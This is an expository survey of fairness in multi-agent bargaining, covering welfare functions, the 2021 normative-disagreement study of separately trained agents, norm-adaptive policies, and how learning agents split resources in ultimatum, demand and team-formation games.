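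A red cross is also clearer than many real-world punishments. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and finds that language models have particular trouble learning arbitrary rules when punishment is this hard to interpret.

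## What counts as a fair split, and what if agents are trained to different answers?

Suppose Red and Blue must again match colours to earn anything, but the payoffs are lopsided. If both cells are red, Red gets 4 points and Blue gets 1. If both are blue, each gets 2. In the earlier version, an even coin toss was an obvious compromise. Here, matching on red gives the higher total, matching on blue gives equal shares, and an even coin toss falls between them on both total and equality.

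This is a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently. To describe it, we need the payoffs the agents can reach together and the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement. Here, the disagreement point is 0 for each agent. The agents can also toss a weighted coin to decide whether to match on red or blue. If they match on red with probability p, Red averages 2 + 2p points per step and Blue averages 2 − p.

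*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with these payoffs to examine what happens when developers train agents separately, each with its own idea of a fair outcome.

### Four rules for choosing an agreement

A welfare function scores each outcome using all agents' payoffs, and so picks one agreement among many. The table gives four common welfare functions. V is an agent's average payoff, d is its payoff at the disagreement point, and M is the most it could get without leaving the other agent worse off than at that point.

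| Rule | What it looks for | Choice in this game (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest V₁ + V₂ | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Highest value of the smaller gain, V₁ − d₁ or V₂ − d₂ | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Highest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal point where (V₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |

The utilitarian rule maximizes the total, counting a point the same whoever gets it. The total is 4 + p, so the agents should always match on red. The egalitarian rule maximizes the gain of the agent that gains less. That agent is Blue, which gains 2 − p, so they should always match on blue. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) trace these two rules to the moral theories they are named after, and describe all such rules as proposals about how people ought to share a surplus.

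The Nash rule multiplies the agents' gains, so a small change is an improvement if it raises one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. The product here is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 4.5 when p is 1/2, an even coin toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Red could gain at most 4 and Blue at most 2, and an even coin toss gives each agent 75% of its maximum.

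The agents need the coin for these last two answers. Without it, the two colours tie under both rules. The Nash product is 4 for either colour, and for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, one agent gets 100% of its best payoff and the other gets 50%, whichever colour they match on.

### Which axioms each rule satisfies

Theorists compare the rules by the properties, or axioms, that a fair rule should have. This table uses the list from Stastny and colleagues, with one correction in the last row.

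| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality: swapping the agents' names changes no scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance: the units of an agent's points don't matter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option that the rule doesn't choose has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
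| Resource monotonicity: raising the payoffs of an outcome makes no agent worse off | No | With a condition | No | With a condition |

John Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms. (The proof assumes that agents can toss weighted coins.)

Multiplying Blue's points by four changes the outcomes to (4, 4) and (2, 8). The utilitarian rule now picks blue and the egalitarian rule picks red, the reverse of before. The other two rules still pick the even toss. This scale invariance is attractive when one agent's points can't be compared with another's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is scale-invariant because it divides each agent's gain by that agent's own best gain, which cancels any multiplier. Garrido-Merchán lists the rule as failing this test, which must be a slip.

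The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fails the next axiom because it depends on each agent's best possible payoff. Suppose the agents could also choose an outcome worth 0 to Red and 3 to Blue. No rule picks this outcome, but it raises Blue's best payoff to 3, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice from (3, 1.5) to (2.4, 1.8). The Nash choice does not change.

Suppose instead that matching on red becomes worth 6 points to Red rather than 4. Under the Nash rule, the agents should then match on red three-quarters of the time, and Blue's average falls from 1.5 to 1.25 even though no outcome became worse for either agent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also lowers Blue's average, to about 1.43, although Stastny and colleagues list it as avoiding this problem. It protects both agents from such losses only when the change leaves their best possible payoffs the same. The egalitarian rule protects them as long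 as it was giving them equal gains before the change.

The rules can also disagree about how to divide a single good. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, two agents share a pie. The first agent's utility equals its share, while the second's equals the square root of its share, so each extra slice adds less utility than the one before. The Nash rule gives the first agent 66.7% of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give it 61.8%. All three give the second agent less than half because it already gets fairly high utility from a small slice.

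### Fighting as the fallback

For agents that overwrite each other's cells, the disagreement point is usually what each would earn if they kept fighting. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all depend on this point. On the strip of ten cells, each worth one point per step to either agent, if Red repaints so fast that a permanent fight would earn it 4 points per step and Blue nothing, all three rules give Red seven cells and Blue three. Each agent then gains 3 points per step by ending the fight. The utilitarian rule doesn't favor any split, since the total is 10 however they divide the cells.

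So an agent can gain from being good at overwriting even if it never overwrites anything. It can even gain by making the fight worse for the other side. A designer who thinks an agent shouldn't get more cells for its skill at overwriting needs a different disagreement point, such as an equal division. The equality index doesn't depend on the disagreement point, and it is 0.8 for the split of seven and three.

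### When the fair answer is obvious

Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs (a, b) that the agents can reach, they can also reach (b, a). Their example is a matching game with outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3). An even coin toss between the two outcomes gives each agent 2.5 points on average, and no other agreement scores higher under any impartial rule. Under the utilitarian rule, the even toss ties with every other weighting of the coin.

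An asymmetric game may have no such answer, though impartiality can still rule out some outcomes. Suppose the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), where Blue gets the second payoff and so prefers (1, 11). An impartial rule must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and both agents do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1). Any impartial rule that favours Pareto improvements must therefore rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). The same argument doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because swapping the payoffs in either outcome doesn't make it worse for both agents than the other outcome.

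Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have trained their agents with incompatible welfare functions. For example, two companies might train negotiating programs on different but defensible fairness rules, without discussing those rules before the programs meet.

### Testing agents that trained apart

The 2021 study tested this with four games. Two, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single cooperative outcome that all agents can recognise. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it takes but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

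The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems: the lopsided matching game, repeated many times, and a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. Both players must step on the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A rule based partly on equality lets the other player collect some disagreement coins to catch up.

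The researchers used two training methods. One was LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, which trains an agent to take account of how its actions change what the other learns. It has no explicit welfare function. The other was a version of tit-for-tat for games where a single move doesn't show whether a player is cooperating. An agent of this kind works as follows:

- Before play, it learns a pair of cooperative policies that maximise a chosen welfare function, and a punishing policy that minimises the other agent's reward.
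- During play, it compares what the other agent earned by its actual move with what the cooperative move would have earned it.
- If the other agent has gained too much by deviating, it punishes for a while and then goes back to cooperating.

Some of these agents used the utilitarian rule, and others used an "inequity-averse" rule, which takes the total reward and subtracts β times the gap between the agents' recent rewards. In the matching game, if the gap is measured per step, red scores 5 − 3β and blue scores 4, so blue scores higher when β is above 1/3.

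Testing agents with the partners they trained with is called self-play, and testing them with partners that trained separately is called cross-play. To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers scored each result from 0, for the disagreement point, to 1, for the best possible outcome. They calculated this under every welfare function used in the game and kept the highest score:

score = max over w of (w(outcome) − w(disagreement)) / (w(best outcome) − w(disagreement))

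Matching on red and matching on blue both score 1, so the score measures whether the agents agreed on something reasonable, not whether the agreement was fair. An equality index couldn't replace it, because equality is also high when both agents defect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found this with pairs of language models.

When agents that had trained separately played each other (cross-play), they generally still cooperated in the two games with one cooperative outcome. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly if they had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones.

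The detailed results for the tit-for-tat agents are more mixed than this summary suggests. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12. With the rules swapped, the score was 0.92. A likely reason is that in the first case each agent followed the rule that favoured itself, so their claims conflicted. In the second, each would accept less than the other was willing to give, so neither had anything to punish. If so, different ideas of fairness do the most damage when each agent's idea favours itself.

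The evidence from LOLA is also weaker in this game. Most LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian play, so the researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. Pairing agents from the two groups caused little extra failure. In the matching game, however, separate LOLA runs settled on different colours, so agents from different runs failed to match.

### When fairness looks like cheating

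A mismatch harms the agents differently in the two bargaining games. In the matching game, a utilitarian Red keeps its cell red while an egalitarian Blue keeps its cell blue. Neither gains from this, so neither detects cheating or punishes the other. Both keep earning nothing because their policies include no response to a partner that follows a different rule.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, an inequity-averse agent earns extra points whenever it takes a disagreement coin. Under a utilitarian partner's policy, the agent should leave that coin alone, so the partner treats taking it as cheating and punishes the agent. Yet the inequity-averse agent is following an impartial rule and would accept the same behaviour if the roles were reversed.

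The same thing could happen with painted cells. In the earlier strip, Red values the five left-hand cells at four points each and Blue values every cell at one. A utilitarian Red expects to keep all five, but an egalitarian Blue expects Red to keep only two, so it repaints the other three. Red then paints them back. An observer who saw only the number of overwritten cells couldn't tell this dispute from ordinary greed.

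Stastny and colleagues prove that in a class of repeated games, two agents can each follow an optimal policy for their own welfare function and still end up punishing each other forever. Each policy is a grim trigger, which permanently punishes any departure from its own rule.

### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" policy, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If the other agent deviates from it, the tit-for-tat agent checks whether the deviation fits another impartial welfare function. If it does, the tit-for-tat agent picks again at random from its own set. Otherwise, it punishes the other agent.

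The table shows the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game.

| First player | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent is enough to prevent most of the damage. In the matching game too, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

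If both agents accept both rules in the matching game and pick at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each time. They are equally likely to end up on either colour, so over many pairings their payoffs average close to (3, 1.5), the payoffs given by the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Each individual pair still settles permanently on either (4, 1) or (2, 2).

### The price of being flexible

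A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up on the stubborn agent's terms. Suppose each developer can build an agent that accepts either rule, or one that insists on the rule that favours it. Leaving out the few steps that the agents need to settle, the average payoffs are:

| | Blue accepts either rule | Blue insists on the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Red accepts either rule | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
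| Red insists on the utilitarian rule | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each developer chooses an insistent agent a third of the time, so the agents fail to agree in one pairing out of nine. The flexible design has therefore moved the conflict from the grid to the developers' choice of agent.

Stastny and colleagues write that making one agent flexible leaves both sides at least as well off. This is true when the partner follows a single fixed rule, but when Blue is already flexible, Red loses a point on average by becoming flexible too.

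They also argue that no design can avoid the trade-off completely. Suppose Red insists on the utilitarian rule and Blue on the egalitarian one, and each rule's pair of policies is an equilibrium. If Red could get more than 2 points against Blue's policy, it would gain by leaving the egalitarian agreement, which would then not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Blue can't get more than 1 point against Red's policy. Two such agents can therefore earn at most (2, 1). An agent that does better than this against a partner with a different rule has made itself exploitable.

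Even (2, 1) is much better than nothing. The agents could reach it by matching on red in a third of the steps, matching on blue in another third, and deliberately mismatching in the rest. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair. This principle leads to almost the same point as (2, 1).

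In this game, Blue can accept 1 point or a little less, as long as Red gets less than the 2 points it would have had under Blue's rule. Red can accept less than 4, as long as Blue gets less than 1. They settle on just under 2 points for Red and just under 1 for Blue. Red gains nothing by pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness, because it would have earned more by accepting Blue's. However, two honest agents waste about a third of the 4.5 points they would share under the even coin toss.

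A commenter on the post proposed dropping the extra penalty and giving each agent exactly what the other considers its fair share, which here is (2, 1). Another commenter objected that an agent would then lose nothing by treating its partner badly, because its payoff would depend only on the partner's rule. Even a tiny penalty prevents this. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't treat as exploitation.

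*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes another way to reduce the waste when plans clash, without changing the plans themselves. Each player submits a program that specifies a default plan and a set of outcomes the player would accept instead. If the defaults clash and the players' sets overlap, the programs switch to an outcome in the overlap.

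### When agents don't know each other's rewards

The 2021 tit-for-tat agents could check each other's behavior because they knew each other's rewards exactly, both in training and during play. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Developers may use different simulators, and they may have reasons to lie about their agents' rewards.

In the matching game, an agent could gain by lying. If the agents use the utilitarian rule, Blue gains by claiming four times its true points, which moves the agreement from red to blue. If they use the egalitarian rule, Red gains by claiming a quarter of its true points. Neither lie changes the outcome under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, but claims about the disagreement point can. If Blue convinces Red that Blue could earn 1 point alone, Blue's payoff under the Nash rule rises from 1.5 to 2.

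The study made other simplifying assumptions. There were only two players, the researchers wrote the list of acceptable welfare functions by hand, and the agents switched between those functions by a fixed procedure. The agents also shared a correct model of the game. Real agents might agree on what is fair and still clash because they disagree about the facts, such as how many berries a field will produce.

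No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with more agents or larger grids, so the evidence for the sharp drop in cross-play still comes from two small games. Related work since 2024 mostly uses language models, which negotiate in words and often have to infer the other side's preferences.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) compared self-play with cross-play. Claude 2, a 2023 model, was excellent at reaching agreements with copies of itself, but its agreement rate ranked lower when it negotiated with other models. This resembles the 2021 result, though the models also differed in general ability, so different ideas of fairness may not be the cause.

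More recent experiments suggest that such differences exist. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate from probabilities, in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents pushed for as much as they could get and often rejected offers. People made concessions that the study attributes to fairness norms, and language models accepted most offers. Agents that behave this differently could still reach similar overall totals, so the total is a poor guide to how a mixed pair would bargain together.

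A model's behaviour may also depend on how much the agents' positions differ. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that valued a good slightly differently still acted alike, although one of them could have earned more in the short run by deviating. When their valuations differed greatly, they switched abruptly to selfish play. If this holds more widely, a shared habit of fairness would help least in the most lopsided bargaining problems.

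*Sharing the Road* (2026) ran 135 trials in which language-model agents bargained over road space for self-driving and human-driven vehicles. When only one side was given a fairness-oriented objective, the effect depended on which side had it. Similarly, in the asymmetric Coin Game, the same two rules in opposite roles scored 0.12 and 0.92.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closest to the original idea of normative disagreement. Its language-model agents look up opposing ethical principles in philosophical texts, then divide resources in a task where no allocation satisfies every welfare function. Unlike the 2021 agents, they can argue about which principle should apply, a next step that Stastny and colleagues had suggested.

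Agents that can talk to each other may still bargain poorly, however. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they reached agreements easily, but the agreements were rarely both efficient and even. The standard for an even deal was fairly lenient, since a split of 72% to 28% would have passed. It required the product of the two sides' shares of the possible surplus to be at least 0.20.

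## Do learning agents reach an equal split when they bargain directly?

The agents that Stastny and colleagues tested in 2021 had a rule for judging which agreement was fair. Most learning agents don't, and only try to increase their own reward. If two agents without such a rule could settle a dispute over cells by naming the shares they want, instead of repainting, whether they divided the cells equally would depend on who makes the offers, how much they lose by waiting, and how they learn.

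### Three bargaining games

In the Nash demand game, Red and Blue each name a number of cells at the same time. With ten cells to divide, each agent gets what it asked for if the two demands add up to ten or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any two demands that add up to exactly ten are an equilibrium, whether or not the split is equal. For example, if Red asks for 8 and Blue for 2, either agent would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to demand all ten cells forever, since neither could gain by lowering its demand alone.

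In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If there are ten cells to split, a responder that cares only about its own share should accept even one, so the proposer should keep the other nine. But *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014) notes that human proposers hardly ever offer less than about 20%, and that responders usually reject offers that low.

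In the game of alternating offers, a responder that rejects an offer makes the next one, but the pie shrinks by a factor d each time. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that this game has only one reasonable outcome if it can go on forever. Let x be the share that the proposer keeps. A responder that rejects becomes the proposer, and would then keep x of a pie that is worth only d. So the first proposer has to offer d × x, which leaves it with 1 − dx. Setting this equal to x gives

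x = 1/(1 + d)

| Discount factor d | First proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.497 |

Without a deadline, the split is nearly equal if delay reduces the value of a deal only slightly. A known deadline changes this because the last offer is an ultimatum. Chang (2020) explains in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the proposer has all the power when there is one round, and that the advantage passes to the other player when there are two. If a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, the first proposer should get everything in a one-round game, 0.10 of the total in a two-round game, 0.91 in a three-round game, and still only 0.34 in a ten-round game.

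### Why learners may not follow the theory

The prediction for the ultimatum game assumes that the responder knows a small share is better than none. A learning agent has to discover this from its rewards, and it does so slowly because the difference is small. If Red offers Blue one cell out of ten and Blue rejects, Blue loses one cell and Red loses nine, so Red learns much more from each rejection than Blue does.

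Alvin Roth and Ido Erev simulated bargaining in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), with learners that repeated an action more often the more it had earned them. Proposers learned to avoid small offers faster than responders learned to accept them. John Gale, Kenneth Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995). In their model, a population can settle on offers well above the minimum if responders make more mistakes than proposers, which is plausible because responders lose less by their mistakes.

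Suppose Red can offer Blue one or five of ten cells. A low offer earns Red nine cells if Blue accepts it, and an equal offer earns five for certain. Red does better with the equal offer if Blue rejects the low one more than 4/9 of the time. Once Red stops making low offers, Blue loses nothing by being willing to reject them, so it has no reason to change.

Errors can also favour equality in the Nash demand game. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), Peyton Young imagined two large populations, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs to divide a pie. Each agent looks at a sample of recent demands from the other side and makes the demand that would have done best against them. Occasionally an agent makes a random demand instead.

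In one example, landlords and tenants divide 100 points, with demands in steps of 10, and by custom landlords get 70 and tenants get 30. If a share p of the tenants in a landlord's sample demanded 40 by mistake, asking for 70 earns the landlord 70(1 − p) on average, while asking for 60 earns 60 for certain. The landlord therefore lowers its demand once p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. A tenant lowers its demand only when more than 1/3 of the landlords in its sample demanded 80. Under an equal custom, the threshold is 1/5 for both sides.

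An unequal custom is easier to break than an equal one because the side with the larger share loses more when demands clash, so it gives way sooner. Young proved that when errors are rare, a population spends almost all its time in the long run near the Nash bargaining solution. This solution is an equal split if both sides value the points the same way and have the same amount of information about past demands. If the same kinds of agent can appear on either side, the long-run outcome is an equal split even when agents differ.

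Garrido-Merchán lists a related finding that noisy independent reinforcement learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another would give every agent more. In a game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is usually the one where the agents' losses from deviating alone have the larger product. If Red can demand 5 or 8 cells and Blue can demand 5 or 2, Red would lose 5 cells by moving from the equal split to a demand of 8, and Blue would lose 3 by moving to a demand of 2, so the product is 15. From the 8–2 split, the losses are 3 and 2, so the product is 6. The equal split is therefore risk-dominant, and noisy learners should tend to select it.

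### Identical agents, unequal classes

Bargaining agents can take a very long time to reach their long-run outcome. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001), Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young gave every agent the same abilities and a choice of three demands, 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent remembered its recent partners' demands and usually chose the best reply to them. When the agents all looked alike, they often settled on 50 each.

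The researchers then gave each agent one of two colours, which had no effect on the payoffs, and let agents keep separate memories for each colour. In some runs, agents of one colour came to demand 70 from agents of the other, who came to demand only 30. Chance early in the run determined which colour got the larger share. Each agent's demand was then the best it could make, given what it remembered.

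A dominant agent should switch to 50 once more than 2/7 of the other colour's remembered demands were for 50. An agent under the equal custom should lower its demand to 30 only once more than 2/5 were for 70. The equal custom is again harder to break, but long memories make the unequal one hard to break too. If each remembered demand has a 5% chance of being a mistaken 50, the share of 50s exceeds 2/7 about 1.2% of the time for an agent that remembers 10 demands, and about 0.03% of the time for one that remembers 20. Many agents would have to pass this threshold together before the custom changed.

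An agent that plays the same opponent repeatedly can learn more about it. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, designed players that see each other's demands only after making their own. Each player counts how the opponent has responded in each situation and uses those frequencies to predict what it will do next. For example, if Red has asked for six cells four times and Blue lowered its demand after three of them, Red would put the chance of Blue lowering its demand the next time at roughly 75%.

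Each player's reward combines its own winnings with a measure of how fully the two players used the opportunities in the game, and the players can weight these parts differently. Guy and colleagues report that this helped players coordinate, agree more often and earn more profit. But the second part of the reward gives players a reason to agree, not to share equally, because demands of 8 and 2 use up ten cells just as fully as demands of 5 and 5.

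### Learners in the ultimatum game

De Jong and colleagues put learning agents in a population where some members already played fair. The agents bargained over 10 points in each game. Each agent used a single number as both its offer and the smallest offer it would accept.

An agent learned this number with a learning automaton, a simple method that keeps a bell curve over the possible values. It tests the centre of the curve and a random value drawn from it, then shifts the centre towards whichever earned more. The basic method learns nothing if both attempts fail, so the researchers added a rule that after two failures, a proposer offers more and a responder accepts less.

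Half the learners started with offers near 0.01, and the other half with offers near 4.5. Some populations also contained agents that always offered 4.5 and rejected anything lower. Agents played their neighbours in a network, 3,000 games each on average, with roles assigned at random. In half of the experiments, they could also drop a neighbour that offered too little and connect to one of that neighbour's neighbours instead. For example, an agent that wanted 4.5 and met one offering 0.5 had a 40% chance of trying to do this.

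The table shows the results for populations of 50, with averages that include the fixed players.

| Agents fixed at 4.5 | Average offer, no rewiring | Average offer, rewiring | Agreement, no rewiring | Agreement, rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 63% | 63% |
| 30% | 2.87 | 4.45 | 59% | 81% |
| 50% | 4.12 | 4.47 | 70% | 89% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 4.49 | 87% | 96% |

Without fair players, the offers sank to almost nothing. With 30% fair players and no rewiring, so that agents could not drop their neighbours, the learners averaged only about 2.2, and they agreed with each other and with the fair players less often than before. With rewiring, they averaged about 4.4. In populations of 100 with rewiring, even 10% fair players brought the average close to 4.5.

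De Jong and colleagues call the slide towards zero an artefact rather than confirmation of the theory, because their automata moved down more easily than up. In a small test, two learners played with a fixed agent that offered 4.5 and accepted anything from 1 upwards. Its low minimum soon led the learners to offer 1 and accept 1 as well, and its generous offers had no lasting effect on them.

Even with offers of 0.01, the agents earn similar rewards on average because their roles are assigned at random. Each agent proposes in about half of its games, getting nearly everything in those and nearly nothing in the rest. If all offers were accepted, every agent would average 5 points per game, but only 63% were accepted, so the average was about 3.2 points.

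### Threatening to walk away

Chang trained neural networks in a game that allowed more bargaining. In a simplified version, the pie shrank by 10% per round, and an agent could offer its partner either half or a tenth of it. Early in training, the second player earned little. It then learned to reject low offers, and its reward rose as the first player's fell.

In the full version, the agents divided three issues at once, and each agent could value them differently. One network made offers and another decided whether to accept. At first the accepting network accepted every offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began rejecting them all, which reduced both rewards to −1. The offering network then offered more, and the two reached fairer deals.

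Game theorists call this a non-credible threat, because a rational responder wouldn't make itself worse off by carrying it out. A learning agent may still refuse, though, because it hasn't yet unlearned refusing. Chang compares this to evolutionary models of the ultimatum game in which players can see each other's past decisions, so a player known to reject low offers gets better ones.

The networks also did well when the pie grew by 30% per round. They waited almost until the deadline at round 20, when the pie was 146 times its original size. In the last round, the first player still made the low offer 47% of the time, so the agents had learned to wait, which benefited both, but not to share the larger pie reliably.

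These results all come from one arrangement of preferences over the three issues, and Chang presents them mostly as training curves. Fairness also depended on the opponent. The network learned to exploit an opponent that only matched the size of the network's concessions. When the opponent also estimated the network's preferences, the network learned to settle near the Nash bargaining solution within four moves.

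### Bargaining over who is in the team

With three or more agents, bargaining also decides who gets left out. A common standard for dividing the proceeds is the Shapley value, which pays each agent what it adds to the team on average, over every order in which the agents could join:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of agents that joined before agent i, and v gives the value a team can produce.

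For example, say a job needs a total strength of 15, and three agents have strengths of 8, 7 and 7. The strongest agent can do the job with either of the others, but the two weaker agents can't do it together. Of the six orders in which the agents could join the team, the strongest agent completes it in four and each weaker agent completes it in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although their strengths are almost the same. If the strengths were 8, 8 and 7, any two agents could do the job and each agent's value would be 1/3.

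In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) tested whether independent learners would arrive at such shares. They trained five agents for 500,000 games. The agents' strengths varied around 6, and a team needed a total strength of 15 to do the job. In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward, and every member of that team had to accept. If any member refused, either the game ended and nobody received anything, or another randomly chosen agent made a proposal.

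The other version took place on a 15 by 15 grid with coloured patches. The agents on a patch formed a team, and each set the share it demanded. The game ended when the agents on one patch were together strong enough and their demands added up to no more than the reward. If that didn't happen within 100 steps, no agent got anything.

Over many games, the agents' average rewards followed the Shapley values closely in both versions, except in groups where some agents had far more power than others. In those groups, the strong agents still earned more than the weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values.

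Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the agents failed to see how strong their position was. They gave the agents the Shapley values, and the gap remained. A small network also learned to calculate the values from examples, so a network can represent them. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from the learning process, in which each agent has to adapt to a particular set of rules while the other agents keep changing.

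Individual games could still end unfairly despite these averages. In one illustrated grid game, two agents took 3 and 4 of the 7 available points and the other three got nothing, which gives an equality index of 0.37. Rewards even out across games only if different agents get left out in different games.

### Equal shares for those who are in

*Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three delivery companies that could save money by serving each other's customers. Each company had a depot and three customers, and the companies' agents bargained over which companies would cooperate and how to divide the savings. A randomly chosen agent proposed a deal in each of up to ten rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95.

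The researchers ran the main experiment ten times. At first, proposers claimed up to 90% of the savings, and responders sometimes accepted. The responders then learned to reject such offers in the hope of making the next proposal themselves. In the end, the proposers offered nearly equal shares, and the agents agreed after an average of 1.03 rounds.

The reasoning from the alternating-offers game also explains why the shares were nearly equal. If three agents must all agree and each is equally likely to propose, each can expect a third of the savings in the next round. Discounted by a factor of 0.95, that is worth 0.95/3 ≈ 0.317 of the savings now. A proposer has to offer each of the other two that much and can keep about 0.367.

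But equal shares within a team can leave somebody out. In an example by Mak and colleagues, three companies save 0.88 by working together. Companies 1 and 2 save 0.76 without the third, and the other two pairs save 0.24 and 0.01. The table compares three ways to share the savings.

| Arrangement | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equal shares | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
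| Only 1 and 2, equal shares | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |
| All three, Shapley value | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

If the agents expect to split everything equally, companies 1 and 2 do better without company 3, and the group wastes 0.12 of the possible savings. Such cases aren't rare, since a simple bot that always proposed including everyone on equal terms chose the most profitable team only 62% of the time. The trained agents chose it 77% of the time.

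The exclusions also explain why the agents' average rewards followed the Shapley value fairly well, with an R² of 0.76, even though the agents split equally. Companies that contributed little were usually left with nothing, so their average rewards were low. Mak and colleagues conclude that the outcomes were fair, which is reasonable if fairness means reward in proportion to contribution. A company that contributes little because its customers are badly placed might not accept that definition.

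### How equal agents learn unequal bargains

Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, prove that learners need not drift towards equality even when none of them has an advantage. They study a hiring market where a firm and a candidate bargain over the value of employing the candidate, and all candidates are equally productive.

Both sides learn with an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. At each step, an agent adds up what each possible strategy would have earned against the other's past moves. It subtracts a small penalty for differing from a fixed reference strategy, then picks the strategy with the highest result. If strategies tie, a responder picks the one with the highest minimum offer it will accept, and a proposer picks the one with the highest offer.

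In the ultimatum game, the responder's final share is the lowest of the proposer's first offer, the responder's first minimum, and the minimum in the responder's reference strategy. If the pie is 1, the proposer first offers 0.3, and both minimums are 0.5, the responder ends up with 0.3.

| Step | Offer | Responder's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No deal |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Responder gets 0.5 |
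| 5 onwards | 0.3 | 0.3 | Responder gets 0.3 |

Either agent could have secured a deal at the first step by conceding, so the proposer then raises its offer to 0.5 and the responder lowers its minimum to 0.3. The responder now gets half. By the end of step 4, however, an offer of 0.3 would have earned the proposer 0.7 three times, or 2.1 in total, while an offer of 0.5 would have earned it 0.5 four times, or 2.0, so the proposer goes back to offering 0.3. The responder keeps its minimum at 0.3 because that minimum would have earned it something at every step so far, including the first.

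This resembles the small test by de Jong and colleagues, in which the learners' offers fell to the lowest minimum in the group. In both cases, the proposer learns the smallest offer its partner will accept, and the partner learns to accept what it is offered.

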